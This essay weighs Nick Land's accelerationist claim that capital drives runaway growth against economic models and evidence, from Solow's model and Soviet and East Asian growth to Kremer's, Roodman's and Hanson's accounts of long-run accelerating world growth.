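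If some quantity grew by the same factor in each gap, the halving of the gaps would imply a positive B, but Land doesn't name such a quantity. B would be 1 if the quantity doubled in each gap and 0.3 if it rose tenfold. A factor of about 3.5 would give 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output.

In fairness, *Meltdown* is full of fiction, and Land left the dates out of the later essays. By 2014 he accepted that accelerationism "has eventually to measure" its object, and he explained why this is hard. Prices are relative to one another. The price of an asset depends on forecasts, so it partly reflects things that don't exist yet. The markets that set prices are also part of what has to be valued. He also suspected that official statistics miss capital in people's homes, such as computers and 3D printers, because statisticians count them as consumer goods. He may be right, but this would hide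 an acceleration only if the missing share of capital kept rising, since missing a constant share would not distort the measured growth rate.

Without a quantity to track, almost any boom can look like confirmation. Spike Art Magazine has called a passage of *Meltdown* "less theory-fiction than an accurate description of the present", citing the money pouring into AI companies. The same article compares the American economy to a house of cards. A speculative bubble also feeds on itself, so a surge of investment can't show which description is right.

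### Workers, buyers and states

Land calls mankind the "temporary host" of capital, not its master. For now, though, the circuit can't run without people who build and repair machines, customers who buy the goods and courts that enforce contracts. Even Böhm-Bawerk, Land's own source in economics, insisted that capital "gives no independent impulse" and only passes on the impulse of labour and nature, as one billiard ball passes motion to another. But he was asking what deserves the credit for output, not how fast output can grow. A tool made by a machine can be traced back to somebody's labour, but that doesn't limit how many steps can come between them.

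Land can also answer that he is describing a tendency. A parasite can grow while it depends on its host, and the word "temporary" implies that capital still needs people. Consumers may be less essential than they look, because firms can buy from one another, as steelworks buy machines and machine makers buy steel. The fully automated farm in Marx's case, which replants its whole harvest, needs neither workers nor customers. Yet that farm doubles every year, which is a constant growth rate, so B is zero and even complete autonomy would not make growth accelerate.

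States are harder to leave out of the circuit. roselyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes an early book in which Land wrote that capitalism had never existed as an "achieved system", because political intervention had always restrained competition. If so, nobody has observed the circuit unrestrained, and its speed is a guess. States also build roads and pay for research, so a circuit without them might well run slower. In the 2014 essay Land allowed that states, companies and research institutions might carry the process forward for a time, and might even abort it. Its growing autonomy is therefore something to measure, for instance by the share of work that still needs people.

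Recent assessments accept part of this picture. Tuomas thinks capital's escape from human control cannot be pure fantasy, because automation already ranges from self-service checkouts to internet algorithms. But he objects that Land treats history as heading for a fixed goal and overlooks the threat of climate change. Growth causes climate damage that in turn harms growth, so the damage would lower B if it became severe enough.

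Oscar Tyler, a doctoral student in philosophy, argues in *The Future Takes Care of Itself* that Land inflates a historical tendency into a basic principle of reality and so overlooks labour, law and colonial violence. Tyler still credits Land with capturing how it feels when algorithmic trading and machine learning move faster than politics can follow. That feeling may be accurate, but it is a poor guide to B, because a trading program can respond within microseconds even in an economy that grows at 2% a year.

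## Can accumulating capital alone make growth run away?

Land's circuit of commerce and industry produces both more machines and better ones. To isolate the effect of adding machines without improving them, Robert Solow's model in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) can be used to work out what would happen if invention stopped while owners kept reinvesting. *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Dimand and Spencer, 2009) quotes Solow's reminder that another economist, Trevor Swan, published the essentials of the same model that year.

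### Growth without invention

The model has a single good, which people can either consume or turn into machines. Output Y depends on capital K and labour L, for example like this:

Y = K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

The exponents add up to one, which gives constant returns to scale. In a competitive market the exponent on capital is also the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital. With labour fixed at 1, each doubling of capital raises output by only 26%.

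People save and invest 25% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, which economists call depreciation. The capital stock therefore changes each year by

0.25 · K^(1/3) − 0.05 · K

| Capital | Output | Investment per year | Wear per year | Growth rate of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4.9% |
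| 8 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.3% |
| 11.2 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0% |

Wear rises in proportion to the number of machines. Investment rises in proportion to output, which grows more slowly than the number of machines, so wear catches up. The two are equal when K^(2/3) = 5, which gives a capital stock of about 11.2 and output of about 2.24. From then on, all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. An economy that starts with more capital than this shrinks to the same point.

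Solow's own version measures output after subtracting wear on machines and lets the labour force grow. Investment then has to equip new workers instead of replacing old machines. If the labour force grows by 5% a year, the arithmetic is the same and output *per worker* settles at 2.24. Total output keeps growing at 5% a year, but the average worker gets no richer.

Dividing the yearly change by K gives the growth rate of capital:

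0.25 · K^(−2/3) − 0.05

The first term has the form s·y^B, where y is capital, s is the saving rate, and B is the capital share minus one, or about −0.67. (If y is output instead, B is −2.) Depreciation eventually stops growth. If machines never wore out, growth would only slow, and output would still be rising by about 0.5% a year after a century.

### Saving more

If people double their saving rate to 50%, capital rises to 31.6 and output rises 41% to 3.16, and then growth stops again.

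The change can look like a new era while it lasts. Output at first grows by 1.7% a year, and the ratio of capital to output takes 21 years to get halfway to its new level. After fifty years, growth is below 0.2%. People also end up consuming less than before, because the economy has more machines than are worth maintaining. Consumption falls from 1.68 (three-quarters of an output of 2.24) to 1.58 (half of an output of 3.16).

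Invention can sustain growth indefinitely. If better methods raise the output of given inputs by 1% a year, output per worker in this economy ends up growing by 1.5% a year. The extra half-point comes from accumulation, because higher output pays for more machines, but it disappears if invention stops. Solow's model took the pace of invention as given, although *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* points out that he knew it might itself depend on the economy.

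### When accumulation doesn't run down

Solow was replying to an earlier model by the economists Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, in which capital and labour can't replace each other. If each unit of output needs five units of capital and people save 25% of output, capital grows by 5% a year as long as there are spare workers to operate it. If the labour force grows by only 3%, the spare workers run out. By Solow's formula, the economy eventually grows at 3% with 60% of its capital in use.

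Growth can go on without new workers if production doesn't need labour. Economists call this the AK model, after its equation, Y = A·K, where A is the output of one unit of capital. With s as the saving rate and δ as the share of capital that wears out each year,

change in K = s·A·K − δ·K

growth rate = s·A − δ

K cancels out, so B is zero. With s at 25%, A at 0.4 and δ at 5%, the economy grows by 5% a year forever. Saving more raises growth permanently here, and doubling the saving rate to 50% triples growth to 15%. But even if people invested everything, growth would be only 35%.

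*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses this equation to study an economy in which AI has replaced workers. There, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As long as A is fixed, growth is exponential, and the growth rate rises only if the machines get better at building machines.

The mathematician John von Neumann had found the same pattern in 1937 in an economy with many goods. He treated workers' food as an input, like fodder for horses, assumed that the number of workers could grow as needed, and had the economy reinvest everything beyond what the workers needed. Suppose that growing 100 tonnes of corn uses up 40 tonnes of corn and 20 of iron, and that making 50 tonnes of iron uses up the same amounts. An economy that starts the year with 80 tonnes of corn and 40 of iron ends it with 100 and 50. It grows by 25% a year for as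 long as it reinvests everything in those proportions. Corn and iron stimulate each other, like commerce and industry in Land's circuit, but B is zero.

Real economies do need labour, so a lot depends on how easily machines can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. It is 1 in the first example and 0 in the Harrod–Domar model. Solow also worked through a case in which it is 2:

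Y = (a·√K + √L)²

Here a sets how productive machines are on their own. Suppose labour is fixed at 1, saving at 25% and depreciation at 5%. If a is 0.6, capital grows by 7.3% a year when there are 100 units of it and by 4.3% when there are 10,000, and the rate never falls below 4%. If a is 0.4, growth stops when capital reaches about 450. Easy substitution is therefore not enough for endless growth, because machines must also produce enough by themselves for saving to exceed depreciation. The economists Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli generalised the point in 1990, showing that accumulation can continue forever if the return on an extra machine stays above a high enough floor.

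Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at no more than one, so labour still limits what extra machines can do.

### Why the growth rate cannot rise

None of these economies accelerates, for a reason that applies to any economy with constant returns to scale. The output of each machine depends only on the number of workers per machine, which falls as capital accumulates and the labour force stays the same. Having fewer workers never makes a machine more productive, so output per machine stays the same or falls. The growth rate of capital is the saving rate times output per machine, minus depreciation. It can therefore rise only if people save a larger share of output, and that share can't exceed 100%.

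If technology is fixed and returns are constant, B is at most zero and accumulation produces at best steady exponential growth. If land is scarce, the prospects for growth are worse, because doubling both capital and labour will less than double output.

This argument assumes that returns are constant and that technology stays fixed while capital accumulates. Someone could challenge either assumption with evidence from actual economies.

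### Growth accounting

Economists estimate capital's contribution to growth by splitting the growth rate of output into three parts:

growth of output = α · growth of capital + (1 − α) · growth of labour + growth of total factor productivity

α is the capital share. If it is one-third and capital grows by 3%, accumulation contributes one percentage point. The last term is the remainder.

Solow applied the method to the United States in *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957). Output per hour of work roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, rising by about 65 cents in 1939 prices. He attributed only 8 cents of the increase, about an eighth, to extra capital and the rest to technical change.

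This is strong evidence that American growth did not come mainly from accumulating machines, but it doesn't show what would happen in a country that actually tried to grow that way.

### The Soviet Union

Soviet planners tried this by raising the share of output that went into investment from 15% in 1950 to over 30% in 1985. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) examines the results, and *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (Popov, 2006) reprints its figures, all in percent per year.

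| Period | Output per worker | Capital per worker | Productivity growth if the elasticity is 1 | Productivity growth if the elasticity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 1960–69 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1970–79 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 1980–87 | 1.4 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Over the whole period, capital per worker rose nearly eightfold and output per worker little more than threefold. Growth slowed in every decade. Solow's model predicts this pattern for a country that relies on accumulation, though economists disagree about how much of the slowdown came from diminishing returns and how much from failing technology.

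The last two columns show the disagreement. If the elasticity is 1, Soviet productivity growth collapsed. If it is 0.4, productivity growth hardly changed, and diminishing returns to capital explain the whole slowdown. Returns diminish severely when machines cannot easily replace workers. In an economy where capital earns a third of income, having ten times as many machines more than doubles output at an elasticity of 1. At 0.4, it raises output by only 30%, and no number of machines could raise it by more than 31%.

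Easterly and Fischer favoured the second explanation. Japan and Korea had also increased capital much faster than output, yet they had prospered, so heavy accumulation alone could not account for the Soviet failure. They argued that Soviet industry differed because it was unusually bad at substituting capital for labour.

Thirteen years later, Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a mistake in their statistics. Their equation let the *level* of technology jump at the start of a new decade, when only its growth rate should have changed. *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?* (Saul, 2017) gives the corrected estimates, in which the elasticity is 0.75 and technical progress falls from 2.9% a year in the 1950s to −0.1% in the 1980s. The margins of error are also much wider. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare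 concluded that economists could learn almost nothing about the elasticity from such data.

In their *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity in a modified version of their model. Saul's slides show that productivity growth also declines strongly in this version, so both explanations may be partly right. When Saul replaced the CIA's series for output and labour with the Conference Board's, the estimated elasticity rose from 0.37 to 0.69, so the estimate is too sensitive to the choice of data to be strong evidence.

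Popov thinks the planners themselves made substitution hard. A factory that stopped to replace old machines would miss its production target, so planners built new plants and kept repairing the old ones. Over 70% of investment in Soviet industry went into expansion, compared with 40–50% in American manufacturing. By the late 1980s, about a quarter of industrial capital had no workers to operate it, and machine-building plants had 63 workers for every 100 machines. This looks a lot like the idle capital in the Harrod–Domar model.

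An accelerationist could object that the Soviet Union wasn't capitalist, and that markets would have made better use of the money. That is quite possible, but it would mean that growth needs something besides accumulation, since the Soviet Union accumulated plenty of capital.

### East Asia

Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong did have markets, and grew extraordinarily fast. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) investigated how much of this growth came from using more inputs. He thanked the government of Singapore for supplying data even though it disagreed with all his conclusions.

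In Singapore, Young's most striking case, output per head grew by 6.6% a year between 1966 and 1990. Over the same years the share of the population in work rose from 27% to 51%, so output per *worker* grew by only 4.0% a year. The proportion of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 16% to 66%. Investment rose from 11% of output in 1960 to 47% in 1984. After adjusting for changes like these, Young found that productivity growth in the four economies was well within the range of Western and Latin American countries.

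In Solow's model with a capital share of one-third, raising investment from 11% to 47% of output eventually doubles output per worker. Singapore's output per worker rose about 2.6-fold between 1966 and 1990, so accumulation could account for much of the gain. But a country can make such a gain only once, because raising investment again by the same proportion would take it to 200% of output.

The economist Paul Krugman brought Young's findings to a wide audience in 1994. Popov describes Krugman's argument as a prediction that East Asian growth would end as Soviet growth did. Park and Lau (2015) call this side of the debate accumulationist. The other side credits the region's success to governments that helped firms export and absorb foreign technology.

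Hsieh (2002) made the main challenge to Young's numbers in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, which estimated productivity from wages and returns to capital instead of quantities. If a country has only added machines, each one should earn less. For example, if capital doubles relative to output and owners still receive the same share of income, the return on each unit must halve. If wages rise and the return on capital doesn't fall, the economy must have become more productive.

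Hsieh found that the return on capital in Singapore had stayed constant. He estimated productivity growth there at more than two percentage points a year above the conventional estimate. His estimate for Taiwan was one point above the conventional one, and for Korea and Hong Kong the two methods roughly agreed. *Markups, Returns to Scale, and Productivity* also revises the figures for Singapore upwards. Its estimate of productivity growth in manufacturing, which allows for firms' market power and returns to scale, is twice the usual one.

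Young's account is therefore much better supported for Korea and Hong Kong than for Singapore. But the dispute gives little support to the idea that capital alone can make growth run away. Singapore was heading for a slowdown if Young is right, and productivity growth contributed a lot alongside accumulation if Hsieh is right.

### Machines that carry new techniques

The best reply to this is that growth accounting counts capital and technology separately, even though new technology comes built into new machines. A mill owner who wants to weave by power has to buy power looms rather than more hand looms, so an economy that stops investing also stops modernising. Economists call such technology embodied, and Solow himself modelled it in 1960.

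Embodiment makes investment more valuable, but mostly for a limited time. Suppose designs improve by 2% a year and a factory replaces each machine after 20 years, so its machines are 10 years old on average. If it starts replacing them after 10 years, the average age falls to 5, and the factory gains five years of progress, or about 10%. After that it improves at 2% a year again, because designs still improve at that rate.

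The reply becomes much stronger if investment also speeds up the designing. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1962 that firms learn by doing. His example was aircraft factories, where the labour needed for an airframe was inversely proportional to the cube root of the number built, so the eighth took half as much labour as the first. He measured experience by total past investment, so that, as Roodman puts it, accumulated investment drives the productivity of labour.

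Learning of this kind is easy to add to Solow's model. Let each worker's efficiency rise in proportion to K^m, where m is the strength of learning. Output is then K^α · (K^m)^(1−α), with labour still fixed at 1. Dividing by K gives output per machine, and its exponent is

B = (1 − α) · (m − 1)

With a capital share of one-third and no learning, B is −0.67, as before. If the whole economy learned as fast as the aircraft factories, m would be one-third and B would be −0.44, so growth would fade more slowly. At m = 1, the economy behaves like the AK model. At m = 1.5, B is +0.33 and growth runs away.

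So accumulation can explode in theory, if doubling the capital stock *more* than doubles each worker's efficiency. Arrow assumed that learning was weaker than that. Paul Romer's 1986 model allowed growth rates to rise over time, but he capped them. The earlier proof doesn't apply to these models because technology no longer stays fixed, and doubling capital and labour together more than doubles output.

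Learning by doing also undermines growth accounting. In an economy with a capital share of one-third, where output and capital per worker both grow by 3% a year, the method attributes one percentage point of growth to capital and two to technology. It gives the same answer whether inventors caused all the growth, as in Solow's model, or investment did, as with m = 1. Solow's figure of one-eighth is therefore a poor guide to what American growth would have been with less investment.

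Changes in investment are more informative. In Solow's model a higher investment share raises growth only temporarily, while at m = 1 it raises growth permanently. The Soviet investment share doubled, but growth in output per worker fell by three-quarters. This is hard to reconcile with an m anywhere near 1, unless Soviet workers learned unusually little from new plants, as they may have if the plants were mostly copies of old ones. In that case, whether investment brings in anything new matters more than how much of it there is.

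Arrow's own evidence also includes a case of learning without investment. Practice alone raised output per hour at the Horndal ironworks in Sweden by about 2% a year for fifteen years, during which the works received no new equipment.

Singapore is the most promising case for the view that investment and learning reinforce each other, since strong learning would explain why its return on capital didn't fall. But foreign technology would explain this equally well. Singapore could buy machines that used techniques other countries had already paid to develop. The world as a whole can't do this, because it has no outside supplier.

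## What makes growth accelerate in economists' long-run models?

Models of world growth over the very long run have to explain where inventions come from. Most use a feedback loop in which people have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people, who have more ideas. Capital is also part of the loop, but its role is smaller than accelerationists suppose.

### The doomsday equation

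Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot made the argument with almost no economics in *Doomsday* (1960). They worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They contrasted people with animals that compete for food, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, whose populations grow more slowly as their numbers rise.

People can do better, on this argument, because they communicate. They form coalitions, until the whole species resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition plays better, so the growth rate rises with the number of people, N:

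growth rate = a · N^(1/k)

This is the equation growth rate = s·y^B, where B = 1/k. To estimate k, the three engineers collected 24 figures for world population over about 2,000 years, leaving out any that seemed copied from another source. The best fit was k = 0.990, which makes B about 1.01, and the curve typically differed from the figures by 7%.

Because B is so close to 1, the growth rate in percent is roughly 99 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. The formula gives 0.1% a year in 1027 and 1% in 1927, and each doubling takes half the remaining time. The trend was so old that, the engineers calculated, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of the singularity to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

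Their own estimate was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The decimal part corresponds to 13 November, which is a Friday in 2026 and also von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the exact day was a joke and that the margin of error could not support such precision (Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes him). Roodman suspects that the three chose the date informally and then fitted the other numbers to it.

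In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the doomsday paper with von Foerster, who meant its joke to encourage people to limit population growth before finite resources did it for them. The doomsday paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold births level with deaths. It warns that without one, our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

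The coalition story is a weak explanation. It gives a reason for B to be positive but none for it to be close to 1. The curve also can't hold at all population sizes, because extending it backwards puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### Ideas and Malthus

A better explanation starts from the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Only one weaver can use a loom at a time, but every weaver in the world can use a better loom design. Economists call such knowledge non-rival. Roodman's post for Open Philanthropy quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison with a candle, which can light another without losing any of its own light. An invention costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million, so a larger population gets more use out of each idea and also has more people who might come up with one.

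Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined non-rival ideas with Thomas Malthus's theory of population. In his simplest model, output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land, which he sets at 1:

Y = A · p^α

Income per person is Y/p, or A / p^(1−α). It falls as population grows, because more people share the same land.

Malthus's contribution is that population rises when income is above a certain level and shrinks when income is below it. Better technology therefore raises income only for a while, until extra mouths bring it back down. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe this as the theory's central hypothesis: before industry, progress led to larger populations that were not much richer. If income always returns to the same level, A must rise in step with p^(1−α), and so

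growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / (1 − α)

If land's share, 1 − α, is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, and doubling technology supports eight times as many.

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people make twice as many inventions, so technology grows at the rate g·p, where g measures how inventive people are. Putting the two parts together gives

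growth rate of population = g/(1 − α) · p

The growth rate is proportional to population, so B is exactly 1. If technology improves by 0.1% a year, population grows by 0.3%. Once population has doubled, technology improves by 0.2% a year and population grows by 0.6%.

Population here means everyone who can share ideas, even if the ideas take centuries to spread. Kremer points out that Belgium was richer than Zaire despite having fewer people, because it could use techniques from all over the world.

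The assumption about inventors is easy to doubt, since later inventions may be harder to make than earlier ones. Kremer considers a pessimistic case in which each invention improves technology by the same fixed amount, and so by a smaller percentage than the last. B then falls from 1 to α (about two-thirds), but growth still accelerates.

Growth might instead accelerate because existing ideas lead to new ones, regardless of the number of people. Kremer calculates that, to match the population record, technology would then have to grow eight times as fast after each doubling of its level. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth rate had not risen by anything close to that much.

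### Kremer's evidence

World population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE. It grew by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. The oldest figures are rough guesses, but random errors in them would tend to hide the pattern of growth rising with population. If a historian underestimates a century's population, the growth that follows looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow faster than they did.

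Using data up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112. Adding the next two decades of data lowered the estimate to 1.03. When he gave every period equal weight, whatever its length, he got 0.91 for the shorter sample and 1.43 for the longer one. He advised treating these estimates with caution. All four indicate that B is positive, but they don't determine its size precisely.

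Many things besides population rose over the course of world history, which limits what a single world total can show. Kremer's other test compares regions that developed separately. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the largest would have had the most inventors and should have been the most advanced when Europeans reconnected them.

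| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population had no effect on technology, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four regions where people survived falling into this order, and a 1 in 120 chance for all five.

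This is better evidence than the world trend, because a worldwide cause of faster progress would not favour large regions over small ones. But there are very few regions, and the model's density for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Land area may also matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. For instance, a bigger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

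### Several inputs that feed one another

Kremer's model has no separate place for reinvestment in machines or schools. Roodman's has one production process with five inputs: technology, capital, population, human capital (people's skills) and natural resources. Apart from natural resources, which stay fixed at first, each input grows by the same kind of rule:

yearly change in input = share of output invested in it · A^φ · Y − wear

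The term A^φ lets technology make investment in an input more or less productive. In Roodman's illustration, the world invests 25% of its output in capital and 2.5% in research.

A simpler economy shows what each input contributes. Output equals technology times the cube root of the product of capital, workers and skills. All four inputs start at 1 unit, nothing wears out, and in each generation every input that output feeds grows by the amount of output. Roodman's post works through the case where output feeds all four, and the other rows use the same arithmetic.

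| Inputs that output feeds | Sum of exponents | Output at start and after one, two and three generations | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1/3 | 1, 1.26, 1.48, 1.68 | −2 |
| Capital, workers, skills | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0 |
| Technology | 1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0 |
| Technology, capital | 4/3 | 1, 2.5, 7.5, 27 | 0.25 |
| All four | 2 | 1, 4, 36, 1,764 | 0.5 |

To derive the results in the table, suppose the inputs that output feeds all have size x, and their exponents add up to n. Output is then x^n, and each of these inputs grows at a rate proportional to x^n / x, or x^(n−1), which rises with x only if n is greater than 1. Output's growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, where B is 1 − 1/n.

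Capital contributes only its exponent to this sum. In the table, output growth is steady if output feeds only technology. Adding capital makes it accelerate, but adding workers or skills instead would have exactly the same effect. Without technology, the exponents of the other three inputs add up to only 1, which means constant returns to scale. The rest of the sum comes from non-rival ideas. Kremer could therefore leave capital to a footnote, where he remarked that including it would make little difference.

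Roodman also shows that when one input grows toward infinity, the others either do the same or decay. An accelerating economy would normally have an explosively growing capital stock, whatever started the acceleration. A boom in capital is therefore weak evidence for Land's view that capital is the driving force.

The table assumes that φ for technology is zero, meaning that a given amount of research always adds the same amount to technology. Roodman reworked figures from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues on American research from 1930 to 2015 and found a φ of about −3. On that estimate, each doubling of technology cuts the yield of research spending by seven-eighths. Growth still accelerates if output feeds all four inputs, but B drops from 0.5 to about 0.15.

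The result changes if the number of workers doesn't respond to output. By Roodman's stability condition, growth in the simple economy then accelerates only if φ is above −2. If output feeds only technology and capital, the closest match to Land's circuit of commerce, industry and invention, φ has to be above −0.5. With φ at −3, growth slows in both cases. When ideas are that hard to find, growth accelerates only if output also produces more people, or something else that can do their work.

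### Why steady growth is the special case

Growth in the simple economy is steady only if the exponents happen to add up to exactly 1. A slightly smaller sum makes growth fade, and a slightly larger one makes it explode. Solow avoided this problem by assuming that technology and labour grow at constant rates, unaffected by output. Roodman compares technology in Solow's model to an anchor that drags along the seabed and limits the ship's speed. When output feeds every input, including technology, nothing outside the economy sets its growth rate.

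Stagnation is also unstable. Roodman simulated two Stone Age economies with the same population, one of which started with 0.3% more technology, capital and skills than the other. The better-equipped economy stagnated for a long time and then grew explosively from around 1800, while the other gradually shrank.

The economist Charles Jones explains steady growth in a way that depends less on luck. If ideas get harder to find while population grows at a constant percentage rate, technology also settles into constant growth. This assumes steady growth in population rather than in technology, which is a more natural assumption given human biology. Roodman objects that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a fairly steady 1.7%. The objection has some force, but Kremer's point about Belgium applies to America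 too. American firms use ideas from abroad, so the country's own population is a poor measure of how many people are inventing for it.

### Random shocks and the year 2047

Roodman wrote his paper in 2020 and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026. To fit the theory to data, he reduced the several inputs to a single quantity, world output, and added chance:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

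Here dY is the change in output over a very short time dt. The first term in the bracket is reinvestment, which accelerates growth if B is positive. The second is a steady gain or loss, such as the forgetting of old skills. dW is a random step, as likely to go up as down, and σ sets the size of the steps. A plague makes the economy smaller, and a smaller economy grows more slowly, so in this equation one shock affects all later growth.

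Kremer's statistical method doesn't carry shocks forward in this way. Roodman compared the two methods on thousands of simulated histories in which he had set the value of B. The estimates from his method had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's.

His preferred data on world output run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. From these data he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He then calculated that if the equation kept holding after 2019, the median year for output to become infinite would be 2047, and the probability that it never would is about 10^−69.

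That probability is tiny because it covers only the chance that endless bad luck would hold back an economy that certainly obeys the equation. The chance that the equation is wrong is much larger, and Roodman found signs that it is incomplete. Output was higher than it predicts during the nineteenth century and has been lower since 1960.

The date is also fragile. Other choices of data give a B between 0.43 and 0.63 and a median year between 2041 and 2073. If Roodman uses world population instead of output, B hardly changes but the median moves to 2175. The preferred estimate also implies that output should have grown by about 7% in 2019. At that rate, the formula t = 1/(s·B) leaves about 26 years, which is roughly why the model's date falls in the 2040s. World output actually grew by 2.9% in 2019, and starting from that rate, the formula gives a date in the early 2080s.

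The sign of B is much more certain than the date. All of Kremer's and Roodman's estimates of B are positive, and constant exponential growth fits Roodman's data for world output far worse than growth with a positive B. The estimates do differ in size. Roodman's B for population is only about half of Kremer's, although most of their population figures come from the same sources.

### When explosion turns into collapse

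Roodman takes the infinite output in his model as a sign that the human economy is unstable, not as a forecast, and an unstable economy can also shrink. When he starts the data a million years ago, the model gives the tiny population of that time a 98% chance of never taking off, because losses outweigh reinvestment in a very small economy.

A large economy can also destroy the natural resources it depends on. In a final simulation, Roodman lets these resources renew by 0.1% a year while production uses up an amount equal to 1% of output. Renewal makes the explosion begin about a thousand years earlier than it did with fixed resources. But output then grows so large that it drains the resources far faster than they recover, and production falls to almost nothing.

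Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, partly because the people in the simulation keep investing the same fraction of output and doing the same damage per unit of output right up to the collapse. Real societies might switch to cleaner energy and use it to purify water and store carbon. He thinks artificial intelligence is the most plausible route to another economic explosion, and also lists it among the possible causes of a collapse.

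## Did growth accelerate smoothly or in a few jumps?

Roodman's equation describes the last twelve thousand years as a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. The economist Robin Hanson argues instead that the world economy grew at a roughly constant percentage rate for very long periods and switched to a much faster rate only a few times. The difference matters for the accelerationist claim because, if growth accelerated smoothly, it was already speeding up long before there were any capitalists.

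### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses 54 estimates of world output from two million BCE to the present. Most came from the economist Brad DeLong, who inferred early output from population estimates. For the oldest dates, Hanson substituted newer population figures of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE.

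He calls each long period of constant growth a growth mode. A new mode begins as a small sector inside the old economy, and the whole economy grows faster once that sector becomes the larger part of it. Suppose farmers are 1% of humanity and double every 909 years, while the number of hunters barely changes. The farmers need about 6,000 years to catch up, and for most of that time the total hardly grows. Afterwards it grows at nearly the farmers' rate. Neither group has changed its growth rate, so B is zero for each, yet the total has accelerated.

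Hanson's preferred version also lets the switch be sharp or gradual. It combines the old mode x and the new mode y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, the two modes add up. A larger value makes the switch between them sharper, and a value just above zero spreads it over a long time. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for the same land, and at 0.094 for the switch to industry, which also made farms more productive.

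| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to previous mode | Growth in output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | (16 doublings of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 145 times | over 580-fold so far |

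Brain size isn't output, but Hanson includes it as the mode that came before people.

B is zero within each of Hanson's growth modes but positive across them. Output grew about 480-fold during the hunting mode, and growth then became about 250 times faster with farming, which gives an average B of 0.89. The same calculation for the step from farming to industry gives 0.95. Over a long enough period, Hanson's series of modes therefore looks much like hyperbolic growth.

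Hanson assumes that the next mode will grow faster than industry by about the same factor as earlier modes outgrew their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The date is less clear. If the economy had grown by as much under industry as it did under hunting or farming before the next mode began, that mode would have arrived in 1996 or 1976. Other methods give dates between 2067 and 2120. In one illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

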